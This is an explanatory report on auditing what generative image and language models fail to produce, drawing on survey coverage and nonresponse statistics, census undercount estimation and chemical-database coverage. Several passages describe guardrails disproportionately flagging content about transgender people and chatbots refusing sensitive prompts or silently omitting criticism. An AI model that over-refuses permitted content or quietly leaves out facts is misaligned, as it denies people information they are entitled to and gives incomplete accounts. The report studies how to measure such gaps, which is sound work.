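# Auditing what a generative model fails to represent or produce

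## What it means for a generative model to leave something out

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs or web pages, and then produces new items of the same kind. What it leaves out is much harder to see than what it can make, because a missing kind of content leaves no trace in the outputs. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a model that had learned from photographs of churches, and found that people, cars and fences take up less room in its pictures than in the photographs. The missing people were absent from the pictures entirely, not smudged or badly drawn.

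A viewer cannot tell from any one generated picture that the model leaves people out, because plenty of real photographs show a church with nobody in front of it. Even a long run of such pictures proves little unless the viewer knows how often people appear in the training photographs. Bau and colleagues knew about the omission because they had those photographs to compare with. Their model is of an older type, but newer image generators have the same problem. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores how far a model over- or under-generates each concept relative to natural images, and gives examples of blind spots from four popular generators.

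### How models produce outputs

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network describes a probability distribution over possible outputs that resembles the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this fitted distribution a generative model. Sampling means drawing one output at random from this distribution. Most current models also take a prompt, an instruction in words that shifts the probabilities. For example, the prompt "a church in the snow" makes some pictures likely and others nearly impossible.

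A model's output distribution is the probability of each possible output, given the model's prompts and settings. An auditor compares it with a reference distribution, which may be the training data, real-world data, a population or another model. A mode is a distinct kind of content in the reference distribution, such as churches with people in front of them. Mode dropping means giving a mode little or no probability, and mode collapse means concentrating outputs on a few modes.

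Most generative models belong to one of three families. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the type behind the church pictures, trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts data with noise, so it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. A language model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per word, with longer pieces for likelier words.

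Auditors who need to compare thousands of images or texts usually turn them into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an item, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. Auditors can then check whether a model makes anything like a given photograph by measuring the distance between the photograph's embedding and those of the model's outputs.

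### Four conditions that look alike in a sample

If an auditor draws 1,000 outputs and finds no example of some kind of content, at least four different things could be true. Here, *r* is that content's share of the reference distribution and *q* is its share of the output distribution.

The model may under-produce the content, meaning *q* is above zero but smaller than *r*, and a larger sample would eventually include some. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that current text-to-image models give surprisingly little variation across repeated samples of the same prompt. They then got varied pictures from the same trained models by optimising the random noise from which generation starts. The models could therefore already produce those pictures, but seldom did under ordinary sampling.

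Structural absence means that *q* is exactly zero under the settings tested. It is routine in language models, because many systems truncate the list of candidate tokens before drawing one. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Every other token gets probability zero at that step. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's token fell outside the cut. This happened for about 18% of tokens with *k* = 10, and for about 8% with either *k* = 50 or *p* = 0.9. If a passage contains even one such token, the model cannot produce that exact passage, though a paraphrase may still carry its content. The same mechanism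 applies in any system that truncates, but the percentages may not carry over to stronger models, because those tested were small by today's standards (the largest has 11 billion parameters).

Content can also be missing because the model withholds it: the model could produce it, but refuses or silently leaves it out.

Finally, content may be absent only under certain prompts. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) separate what an image model does by default from what it can do on request. They wrote 930 plain prompts about 30 everyday objects ("A table in a living room") and 14,641 detailed ones that add an attribute such as a colour or a material. A vision-language model then scored which attributes appeared in the resulting images. Plain prompts about airplanes produced far more passenger planes than any other kind, and few or no military ones. Plain prompts about tables produced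 wooden tables and hardly any glass ones. Some of the models drew a military airplane or a glass table well when the prompt named it.

A model can sometimes produce things that it fails to draw on request. Teotia and colleagues found cases of this, including a large model that drew birds with closed wings under plain prompts but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings. A failed request may therefore show only that the model handles those words badly.

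### Absent compared with what

Whether *q* is too small depends on where *r* comes from. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of one image model on a single public collection of captioned images, then compared the attributes in its pictures with those in the collection. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. For instance, ceramic bowls scored high in both, and wooden bowls scored low in both. Measured against its training data, the model left out few wooden bowls. Measured against the world's kitchens, it may well have left out more, but that would be due more to the collection than to the model. Flying birds were an exception, because they were fairly common in the training images but did not appear under plain prompts, so that loss happened inside the model.

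What a model leaves out depends as much on the decoding settings as on the reference. Garcés Arias and colleagues treat the blind spot they describe as a property of the model and the decoding rule together, since a different rule changes what is reachable even when the model stays the same. Temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, removes nothing by itself, but truncation does, and how much it removes depends on the rule. A rule that drops only tokens below a small fixed probability left as few as 4% of human choices unreachable.

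A complete claim that a model leaves something out includes the content, the prompts, the settings and the reference distribution. "The model never draws glass tables" gives only the content, so nobody can test it without the other three.

### Where content gets lost

The earliest losses happen before training, when developers collect and filter data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven common filters to samples of web text and counted the mentions of people that each one removed. A word list aimed at sexual vocabulary removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A filter that keeps pages resembling a trusted collection of web text removed far more, and affected men more than women, cutting 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. Which groups lose the most mentions therefore depends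 on the filter, and outsiders often cannot find out which one a developer chose. Of the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed, most came without the scripts needed to repeat the filtering, and several well-known models' reports did not mention filtering for harm. Hong (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited a filter for image collections that keeps pictures which match their captions well, and found higher rates of exclusion for data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries.

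What a model leaves out also depends on its training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which averages log(*p*<sub>data</sub> / *p*<sub>model</sub>) over the real data. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data, so minimising it, which amounts to maximising the likelihood of the examples, pushes the model to cover every mode. The usual GAN objective does this much less. According to *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), it behaves like the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own outputs, so a mode the model never produces adds little to the loss. *Generative AI in Depth* (2025) also describes GANs as prone to mode collapse and credits diffusion models with more varied samples.

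I should not be read into this as a guarantee for likelihood training, however.

A model can cover a mode while giving it very little probability. If a mode makes up one in a thousand of the data and the model gives it a thousandth of that probability, the divergence rises by only about 0.006, so the training signal for correcting the gap is weak.

Sampling settings then reshape the distribution the model has learned. Besides truncation in language models, the important setting is guidance, which most image models use to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the model computes one direction of change with the prompt, *v*(*x*|*c*), and one without it, *v*(*x*), and moves along γ*v*(*x*|*c*) + (1 − γ)*v*(*x*). With γ = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect, and larger values exaggerate it. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion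 Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, picked prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two modes at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As they raised γ, one mode's share grew and the other's shrank. The smaller mode did not disappear even at high values, so this is under-production rather than structural absence.

Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's answers through examples, human preferences or rewards, can narrow the outputs further. Teotia and colleagues blame the limited variety in leading image models' outputs on optimisation for human preference alone.

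Finally, the filters that a company puts around a finished product can remove content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails (models that label text as safe or unsafe) and four pretraining filters on web sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. One guardrail marked 68.3% of the sentences mentioning transgender people as unsafe or controversial, against 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. A word list used to filter training data showed a similar gap. The same content can therefore be removed from both the training data and the model's answers. Because the test sentences came from the web and not from a chatbot, the figures do not measure how much any product suppresses.

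### What zero sightings prove

Suppose an output has probability *p*, and an auditor draws *n* independent samples. Each sample misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

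For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Anything more probable than that would appear in at least 95% of such samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where the risk of a side effect could still be as high as 3/*n* even if none of the *n* patients in a trial had it.

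An output that never appears in testing can still appear many times once a generative model is deployed. If it is absent from 10,000 samples, its probability could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 cases in a billion outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

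The bound also loosens when an auditor checks many categories at once, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is missing from the sample by chance. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, correct for this by replacing 3/*n* with ln(*M*/α)/*n*, where *M* is the number of categories and α is the error rate. With 1,000 categories and α = 0.05, the bound is about 9.9/*n*, or 0.1% for 10,000 samples. *M* counts all the categories checked. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only those that failed to appear, which would give a smaller bound, invalidates the guarantee because the sample itself picked out those categories.

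The 3/*n* bound assumes that the auditor recognises the content whenever it appears. If a detector catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also assumes that the samples come from the prompts and settings that matter, so 10,000 samples from an auditor's own prompts don't limit how often the content could appear in response to users' prompts.

More samples lower the bound only slowly. Reaching one in a billion takes three billion samples, and no number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the average over *n* samples is almost always zero when the probability is far below 1/*n*, so it cannot distinguish 10<sup>−10</sup> from 10<sup>−20</sup>.

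### Evidence from outside the sample

A count of zero is easier to interpret when a reference rate is known. If one church photograph in 50 had people in front, a faithful model would produce 150 church pictures in a row without them less than 5% of the time (0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 0.048). So 150 pictures without people would be fair evidence of under-production, but they wouldn't show whether the model can draw people at all. The reference rate can come from real data or from an earlier version of the same model. A drop from the earlier version's rate suggests that the loss happened between the two versions.

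When no rates exist, an auditor can at least check for items on a list of what should appear, but the check will miss anything not on the list. Statistical extrapolation needs no list. It uses the outputs that appeared only once or twice to estimate the total probability of outputs that have not yet appeared, but it does not identify them.

An auditor with access to a language model's token probabilities can calculate how likely a particular text is without waiting for the model to produce it. Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce a given token in response to random inputs, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Using about 65,000 model runs, their methods outperformed plain sampling. With access to an image model's internals, an auditor can take a real photograph and search for the internal input that makes the model reproduce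 it. A poor reconstruction may mean that the model cannot produce the picture, or only that the search did not find the right input.

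## Coverage error and the list of what should be there

Checking a model against a list misses anything the list omits. Surveys have the same weakness, because they reach only people on the list they draw from. Survey statisticians have worked out how far a gap in the list can shift a result and how to estimate the number of people missing from it.

### Target populations and frames

Since the 1940s, statisticians have developed total survey error, a framework for classifying the ways a survey can go wrong. The textbook Bit by Bit, in *The total survey error framework*, distinguishes random errors, which vary from one repetition of a survey to the next, from systematic errors, which push every repetition in the same direction. It also separates problems with what people say (measurement) from problems with whom the survey reaches (representation). Coverage error is a problem of representation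 and is usually systematic.

The target population is everyone the survey is about, and the frame is the list from which it actually draws. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, give telephone lists and population registers as examples of frames. Undercoverage means that members of the target population are missing from the frame, like households without a telephone. Overcoverage means that the frame has entries that don't belong, like business numbers in a list meant for households, or that it lists someone twice. (The University of Michigan's *Coverage error* keeps the word for duplicates and calls the other entries out-of-scope.)

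Coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample, whereas nonresponse occurs later, when someone on the frame gives no answer. The two need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them, even though some statisticians, including the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology in *Survey Coverage* (1990), group them together. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* notes that they are often connected in practice.

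Gaps in coverage can be large even in careful surveys. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology put undercoverage of Hispanic males aged 14 and over at 23% in the Current Population Survey, the main source of US unemployment figures. It also traced some bad frames to vague definitions, and advised survey planners to write "persons aged 17 and under" if that is what they mean by "children". An auditor testing how well a model covers religious buildings likewise needs to define the category first, for example by deciding whether a disused chapel counts.

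The best-known failure is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) recount in *balance*. The magazine contacted 10 million people, got about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 62% of the vote. It drew its sample from its own readers, telephone lists and club membership lists, which left out many poorer voters. But a wrong estimate alone doesn't show whether coverage or nonresponse caused it, and Sarig and colleagues also cite research that attributes most of this error to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

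### How far a gap shifts the result

Let *u* be the share of the target population that the frame leaves out. Let *C* be the average of some quantity among the people it covers, and *U* the average among the people it leaves out. The true average is

*T* = (1 − *u*)*C* + *uU*.

A survey that reaches only covered people estimates *C*, so its bias is

*C* − *T* = *C* − (1 − *u*)*C* − *uU* = *u*(*C* − *U*).

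In words, the bias is the share not covered, times the difference between the covered and the uncovered.

If a sampling frame leaves out 8% of the population, and 20% of the covered people have some attribute compared with 60% of the uncovered, the true rate is 0.92 × 20% + 0.08 × 60% = 23.2%. The survey will estimate about 20%, a bias of 0.08 × (20 − 60) = −3.2 points. A larger sample doesn't reduce this bias, and it can make the result more misleading by shrinking the margin of error. The margin is about 8 points with 100 respondents, which is wide enough to include the true rate, but only 0.8 points with 10,000, which is too narrow to include it.

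In *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020) used the formula to estimate how far a US health survey would go wrong if it moved online. In 402,578 telephone interviews from 2017, 15.0% of people said they had not used the internet in the past 30 days. Among internet users, 14.8% described their health as fair or poor, compared with 38.2% of the others. An online survey would therefore have understated the share of people in fair or poor health by 3.5 percentage points, even if every internet user had answered.

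The same 15% gap biased the smoking estimate much less, by only 0.7 points, because the two groups smoked at more similar rates. Nearly half of people aged 75 and over were offline, yet the binge drinking estimate for that age group moved by just 0.3 points. The error can also change direction. An online survey would understate smoking in the population as a whole but overstate it by 3.7 points among people who had not finished high school. Knowing the size of a gap is therefore not enough to correct for it.

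Statisticians often try to correct a sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. That works only if the sample contains some people who resemble the missing ones. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey about North America that reaches only people in the United States, which no weighting can make representative of Canada. Similarly, an auditor who has tested a model only in English can't reweight the results to find out what the model leaves out in Welsh.

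The same formula applies to an audit. Let *u* be the share of relevant topics missing from the auditor's list, *C* the share of listed topics that the model omits, and *U* the share of unlisted topics that it omits. With the numbers above, the auditor would report that the model omits 20% of topics when it omits 23.2%. The auditor will probably underestimate omissions, because a topic obscure enough for the auditor to miss is also likely to be rare in the training data.

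The auditor can measure *C* but not *U*. Since *U* must lie between 0 and 100%, the true omission rate lies between (1 − *u*)*C* and (1 − *u*)*C* + *u*, here 18.4% and 26.4%. To use these limits, the auditor needs an estimate of *u*, which can come from the census methods described below.

### Two frames in every audit

An audit of a generative model involves two frames, and either can be faulty. The training data is a frame of the world, and the auditor's list of concepts or prompts is a frame of what the model might leave out.

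| | Training data | Auditor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The part of the world that the model should represent | Everything that the model should be able to produce |
| Frame | The collection of texts or images | The concepts or prompts on the list |
| Undercoverage | Things that nobody recorded, or that a filter removed | Topics that nobody thought to list |
| Overcoverage | Spam and repeated pages | Items that don't belong, or one topic under two names |
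| Likely consequence | The model does not learn the content | The audit does not test for the content |

In discussing training data, *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes models as reflecting mainly English-speaking, educated and affluent people, and as less accurate when they simulate the views of rural populations and communities that speak minority languages. It is harder to establish how much damage this does. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) starts from the assumption that training data is a random draw from the target population. It acknowledges that real collections are convenience samples, gathered from whatever was available, but leaves calculating how much that degrades the estimates to future work.

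An auditor will miss omissions of content that isn't on the list, even content that was plentiful in the training data and that the model dropped during training. An auditor who tested the church model from the previous section against a list of architectural styles would never have noticed that the people were missing. If village life in Wales is on the list, the audit can catch its omission even if the training data has almost nothing on it.

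The two frames can also share a gap. For example, an auditor may build a list by counting which concepts are common in the training data. Such a list is good for finding modes that the model has dropped, but it can't reveal anything missing from the data itself.

Overcoverage in the list produces false alarms. If the list includes an item that does not belong in the reference distribution, the audit will wrongly record an omission when the model never produces it. A topic listed under two names is counted twice.

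### Survey error applied to machine learning

Several groups have applied total survey error to digital data and machine learning. Sen and colleagues applied it to research that studies people through posts, clicks and other online traces, where the online platform acts as the frame. Researchers can sometimes collect everything on a platform, which removes sampling error, but people who don't use the platform are still missing. The same is true of a model trained on the whole public web. Sen and colleagues' framework is about using traces to learn what people do, though, and doesn't cover programs that generate new content.

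Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) come closer in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* with their Total Machine Learning Error model. It distinguishes the training population (the process that generates the cases), the training frame (the cases available) and the sample that a developer uses.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave the example of a machine that makes bolts and a box that holds 100 of them. Checking every bolt in the box shows how many of those 100 are defective, but not how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. A generative model is like the machine, and an audit is meant to assess the model itself, so 10,000 outputs remain a sample even if the auditor inspects every one.

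An unbalanced training frame can make a model overcount a rare group, as a case from the Netherlands shows. Experts helped collect websites to train a program to recognise businesses that run online platforms. Half of the collected sites were platforms, compared with only 0.22% of all Dutch businesses with a website. In one comparison, a simple model estimated that there were 2,991 platforms when the true number was 69. Correcting for the mix of cases in training lowered the estimate to 637, and combining several corrected models lowered it to 306, still more than four times the true number.

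Puts and colleagues cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a label or number from examples. They do not quantify most of the errors they identify, and they list what makes training data representative as an open problem.

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research has used total survey error to judge AI tools used in surveys, such as automated interviewers and simulated respondents. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, warn that unrepresentative training data can exclude groups that surveys seldom measure. But they recommend evaluating a tool on validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability, and none of these four criteria checks coverage.

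*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variation in scores on 141 safety test items and attributes 43.8% of it to the panel of three judges and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. An auditor who relies on automated judges to decide whether some content is present would therefore steady the results more by adding judges than by rewording prompts. The paper does not settle whether the test items cover everything they should, and leaves that question to outside data.

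The most direct measurement of undercoverage in generated content comes from work on language models that simulate survey respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes the respondent coverage gap, which is the distance from each real person's full set of answers to the nearest simulated set, relative to the distances between real people. On two US surveys, all six models tested left some real respondents without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer independently from the overall human results. The real respondents serve as the list of what should be there, so the measure can't detect that a model leaves out kinds of people whom the surveys also missed.

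### How a census estimates the people it missed

No census reaches everyone, and the completed forms don't record the people it missed. The US Census Bureau therefore conducts the Post-Enumeration Survey, a second, independent count of a sample of the population, and checks which people in it also appear in the census. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes this matching, which takes place within a sample of blocks. The method is called dual-system estimation, or capture–recapture when ecologists use it to count animals.

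Suppose the census counts *n*<sub>1</sub> people in an area, the survey counts *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* people appear in both. If being in the census makes a person neither more nor less likely to be in the survey, the survey is a fair test of the census. The share of surveyed people who are also in the census, *m*/*n*<sub>2</sub>, then estimates the census's share of the whole population, *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*. Setting the two equal gives

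*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

The estimate covers people whom neither count found, although it can't name any of them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) gives these results from the survey:

| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native people on reservations | −5.64% |
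| Hispanic or Latino people | −4.99% |
| Black or African American people | −3.30% |
| Children aged 0 to 4 | −2.79% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Whole population | −0.24% (not statistically different from zero) |
| Homeowners | +0.43% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |

The census total looks nearly perfect only because errors cancel out. The U.S. Census Bureau estimated that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly, although some of them may be in the total as records that the Bureau filled in statistically. Duplicates and other mistaken entries made up 2.2% of the count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists Black and Hispanic people, young children and renters among the groups that were persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020. An audit that reports only an average can similarly hide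 a model's shortage of some content behind a surplus of other content.

The survey's own frame leaves out college dormitories, nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska. The Bureau therefore makes a separate estimate from births, deaths, migration and other records. For children aged 0 to 4, that estimate shows an undercount of 5.4%, almost twice the survey's figure. The difference could arise because the census and the survey tended to miss the same children, for instance when a parent left a baby off both forms, but it may also reflect the slightly different populations the two methods cover.

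### Counting missing topics with two searches

An auditor can use the same formula to estimate how many omissions an audit has missed. Suppose two teams search independently for topics that a model leaves out. One finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 topics are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 topics, so about 20 remain to be found. If the teams instead list the topics that the model should cover, the same calculation estimates how many are missing from both lists, which gives *u* in the bias formula.

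The estimate is rough even if everything goes well. If exactly 100 topics were missing, the overlap would usually fall between 25 and 35 by chance, which would put the estimate between about 86 and 120. Matching topics can add further error. The teams have to decide whether "Welsh chapels" and "nonconformist churches in Wales" are one topic, and each match they miss raises the estimate.

Shared blind spots do more harm, and they make the estimated total too low. Suppose the model omits 200 topics, of which 100 are easy to think of and 100 are obscure. One team finds 55% of the easy ones and the other finds 45%, while each finds only 5% of the obscure ones. They still find 60 and 50 topics. The expected overlap is 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25, so the formula gives 120 instead of 200. This happens even if the teams never talk, because the same topics are hard for both.

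More generally, if *p* and *q* are the chances that each team finds a given topic, the formula tends towards

*N* / (1 + cov(*p*, *q*) / (*p̄q̄*)),

where *p̄* and *q̄* are the averages over all the missing topics, and the covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is positive when topics that are easy for one team are easy for the other too. A positive covariance pulls the estimate below *N*. Topics that neither team could ever find drop out of the calculation altogether. If there were another 40 of those in the original example, the answer would still be 100.

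Two auditors who ask the same language model to suggest topics, or who both start from English Wikipedia, are likely to have this problem. They would do better to use sources with different gaps, such as a library catalogue and interviews with users. A third search also helps, because it gives three pairs of lists to compare. If the three resulting estimates differ by more than chance allows, some of the searches are not independent. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence of independence, since all three searches may miss the same things. The estimated total is best treated as a minimum, unless the auditors deliberately divided the topics between them, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

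### When the list is complete

Chemistry is a rare case in which auditors have almost the entire list. Chemists built GDB-13, a database of about 976 million small molecules, by listing the possible structures with up to 13 non-hydrogen atoms under fixed rules. In *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models*, Arús-Pous, Blaschke and colleagues (2019) used it to measure how much of a known space a generator can reach. They trained a neural network on one million molecules from the database, about 0.1% of the total, written in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. The network learned to produce such lines one symbol at a time, and the researchers then drew two billion samples from it.

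Even a perfect generator would not produce every molecule in two billion draws, because it would repeat some by chance. If it gave all *N* molecules in the database the same probability, the share it produced at least once would be

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>2,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 87.1%.

The trained network produced 68.9%. Of the missing 31%, about 13 points were therefore due to the limited sample and the other 18 to the model. Few audits can separate the two, because doing so requires knowing the size of the target population and the probability that each item should have.

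Arús-Pous and colleagues then trained 25 networks on different random sets of a million molecules and drew two billion samples from each. A perfect generator would need about 21 billion samples on average to produce the whole database. The 25 networks' combined 50 billion samples missed 5,720,928 molecules, or 0.6% of the database. Molecules with many rings, or with many atoms other than carbon, were the least likely to appear. SMILES marks a ring with a pair of matching numbers, and the network has to place both correctly, which is harder when there are several rings.

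The networks give every symbol some probability at every step, so these molecules are not structurally absent, but the networks clearly under-produce them. The bound in the previous section that corrects for checking many categories at once puts the average probability of each below about 4.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, less than half of an equal share.

The notation caused much of the shortfall. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, depending on which atom the string starts from, and the original networks saw only one standard string for each molecule. In *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models*, Arús-Pous, Johansson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on strings that varied from one pass through the data to the next. The best of these networks produced 83.0% of the database in two billion draws, against 72.8% for the best network trained on standard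 strings. Coverage also depends on the type of model. *Generating Flavor Molecules Using Scientific Machine Learning* summarises a 2021 comparison of seven generators on GDB-13, in which the GANs covered the least.

The test also measured overcoverage. About a fifth of the 50 billion samples (counting repeats) were molecules outside GDB-13, and most of those that Arús-Pous and colleagues examined broke one of the database's rules. The other 22.7% broke none of the rules they checked, partly because of a difference in chemistry software and partly because GDB-13 is not quite complete. When its builders discarded a structure at an early stage, they also lost everything they would have derived from it. Outputs that match nothing on a list are therefore worth examining, because some may belong on it.

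Nobody has a full list of larger molecules. In *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence*, Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026) extrapolated from a smaller database to estimate that about 32 trillion molecules with up to 20 atoms would meet their rules. They sampled this space with two kinds of generator, which produced 5.29 billion and 8.13 billion different molecules, with 1.33 billion in common. They did not use the overlap to estimate a total, but their figures make a good test of the formula. It gives about 32 billion, which is a thousand times too low if their extrapolation is right.

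The two lists were far from independent. The first generator made 300 attempts at each molecular skeleton, although a skeleton of 20 atoms has an estimated total of about 1.6 million possible molecules. The second type of generator was trained on the first one's output. Two independent, uniform samples from 32 trillion molecules would have shared only about 1.3 million.

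## Refusals and silent omissions treated as survey nonresponse

Even with a complete list of topics, an auditor learns only from the prompts that the model answers. Surveys have the same problem with nonresponse. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) distinguishes unit nonresponse, in which someone in the sample gives no answers, from item nonresponse, in which the person takes part but skips some questions.

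A chatbot's refusal to discuss a politician corresponds to unit nonresponse. If the chatbot describes the politician's career but leaves out a conviction for corruption, that corresponds to item nonresponse. Omissions are harder to notice than refusals because a fluent paragraph, unlike a questionnaire, doesn't show a blank where an answer is missing.

### How refusals bias a result

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot's answers about public figures contain criticism, and sends it 1,000 prompts.

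| | Neutral prompts | Sensitive prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share answered | 99% | 40% | 87.2% |
| Answers received | 792 | 80 | 872 |
| Share critical if the chatbot answered everything | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Critical answers expected | 158.4 | 56 | 214.4 |

The auditor sees 214.4 critical answers out of 872, or 24.6%. The true share is 30%, so the refusals lower the observed share by 5.4 percentage points.

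Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives a general formula for this error. Each case *k* has a response propensity ρ<sub>*k*</sub>, the probability that it answers when asked, and a value *Y*<sub>*k*</sub> of the quantity measured. Here *Y*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 if a full answer to the prompt would be critical and 0 if not. Cases with a high propensity appear more often among the answers, so the observed average is roughly the average of ρ*Y* divided by the average of ρ. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

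bias ≈ cov(ρ, *Y*) / ρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the mean propensity. In the example, the average of ρ*Y* is 0.2144 and the product of the averages is 0.872 × 0.30 = 0.2616. The covariance is therefore −0.0472, and dividing by 0.872 gives −0.054, the same 5.4 points.

The bias disappears if every prompt is equally likely to get an answer, or if the likelihood of an answer is unrelated to the quantity measured. If the sensitive prompts had drawn criticism only 20% of the time, like the neutral ones, the same refusals would not have caused bias. The response rate is therefore a poor guide to bias. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the two. It also describes a survey with a 25% response rate whose results were statistically indistinguishable, in 77 of 84 comparisons, from those of a more rigorous survey with a 50% rate.

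However, a low response rate does raise the largest possible bias. Bethlehem calculates that it is more than ten times as large for a Dutch web survey that about 1.3% of adults chose to fill in as for a survey with a 60% response rate.

US government rules require an agency to analyse nonresponse bias if it expects a unit response rate below 80% or an item response rate below 70%. An audit with a response rate of 87.2% would be above either threshold, but its estimate would still be off by 5.4 percentage points.

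### Missing at random and not at random

Whether an auditor can correct the bias depends on why the answers are missing. If refusals are unrelated to anything the audit measures, the answers are missing completely at random, and the only effect is a smaller sample. "Missing at random" is a weaker condition. Sverchkov defines it in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* as meaning that response may depend on information known for the whole population, but not on the outcome once that information is taken into account.

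The example meets this condition if the auditor knows which prompts are sensitive and if, among those prompts, refusal doesn't depend on whether the answer would have been critical. The auditor can then weight each answer by the inverse of its propensity. Each of the 80 answers to sensitive prompts counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, so together they represent all 200 sensitive prompts. This gives the correct share, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%.

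Now suppose that the chatbot refuses the sensitive prompts that would have drawn the harshest answers. The 80 answers it gives are still 70% critical, but the other 120 would have been 90% critical. The true share is then 32.4%, while the weighted estimate stays at 30%. The missing answers are not missing at random, but the auditor can't tell this from the data because the 872 answers are the same in both cases. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow-up* notes that the assumption that answers are missing at random cannot be tested with respondents' data alone.

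The National Research Council describes research that found that volunteers are more likely than other people to answer surveys, even within the same demographic group. Weighting by age or sex therefore can't remove the excess of volunteers among respondents.

*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) discusses the case in which the quantity being measured is itself a cause of nonresponse. Some chatbots may have this problem. If a filter checks each draft answer and blocks the critical ones, criticism causes the nonresponse. If the filter checks only the prompt, the blocked answers are closer to missing at random, because the auditor has the prompts too.

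### Limits that need no assumption about the refusals

The worst-case limits from the previous section also work for refusals. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies them to election polls. In the example, the true share is 21.4% if none of the 128 refused prompts would have drawn criticism and 34.2% if all would have. The gap between the limits, 12.8 points, equals the nonresponse rate.

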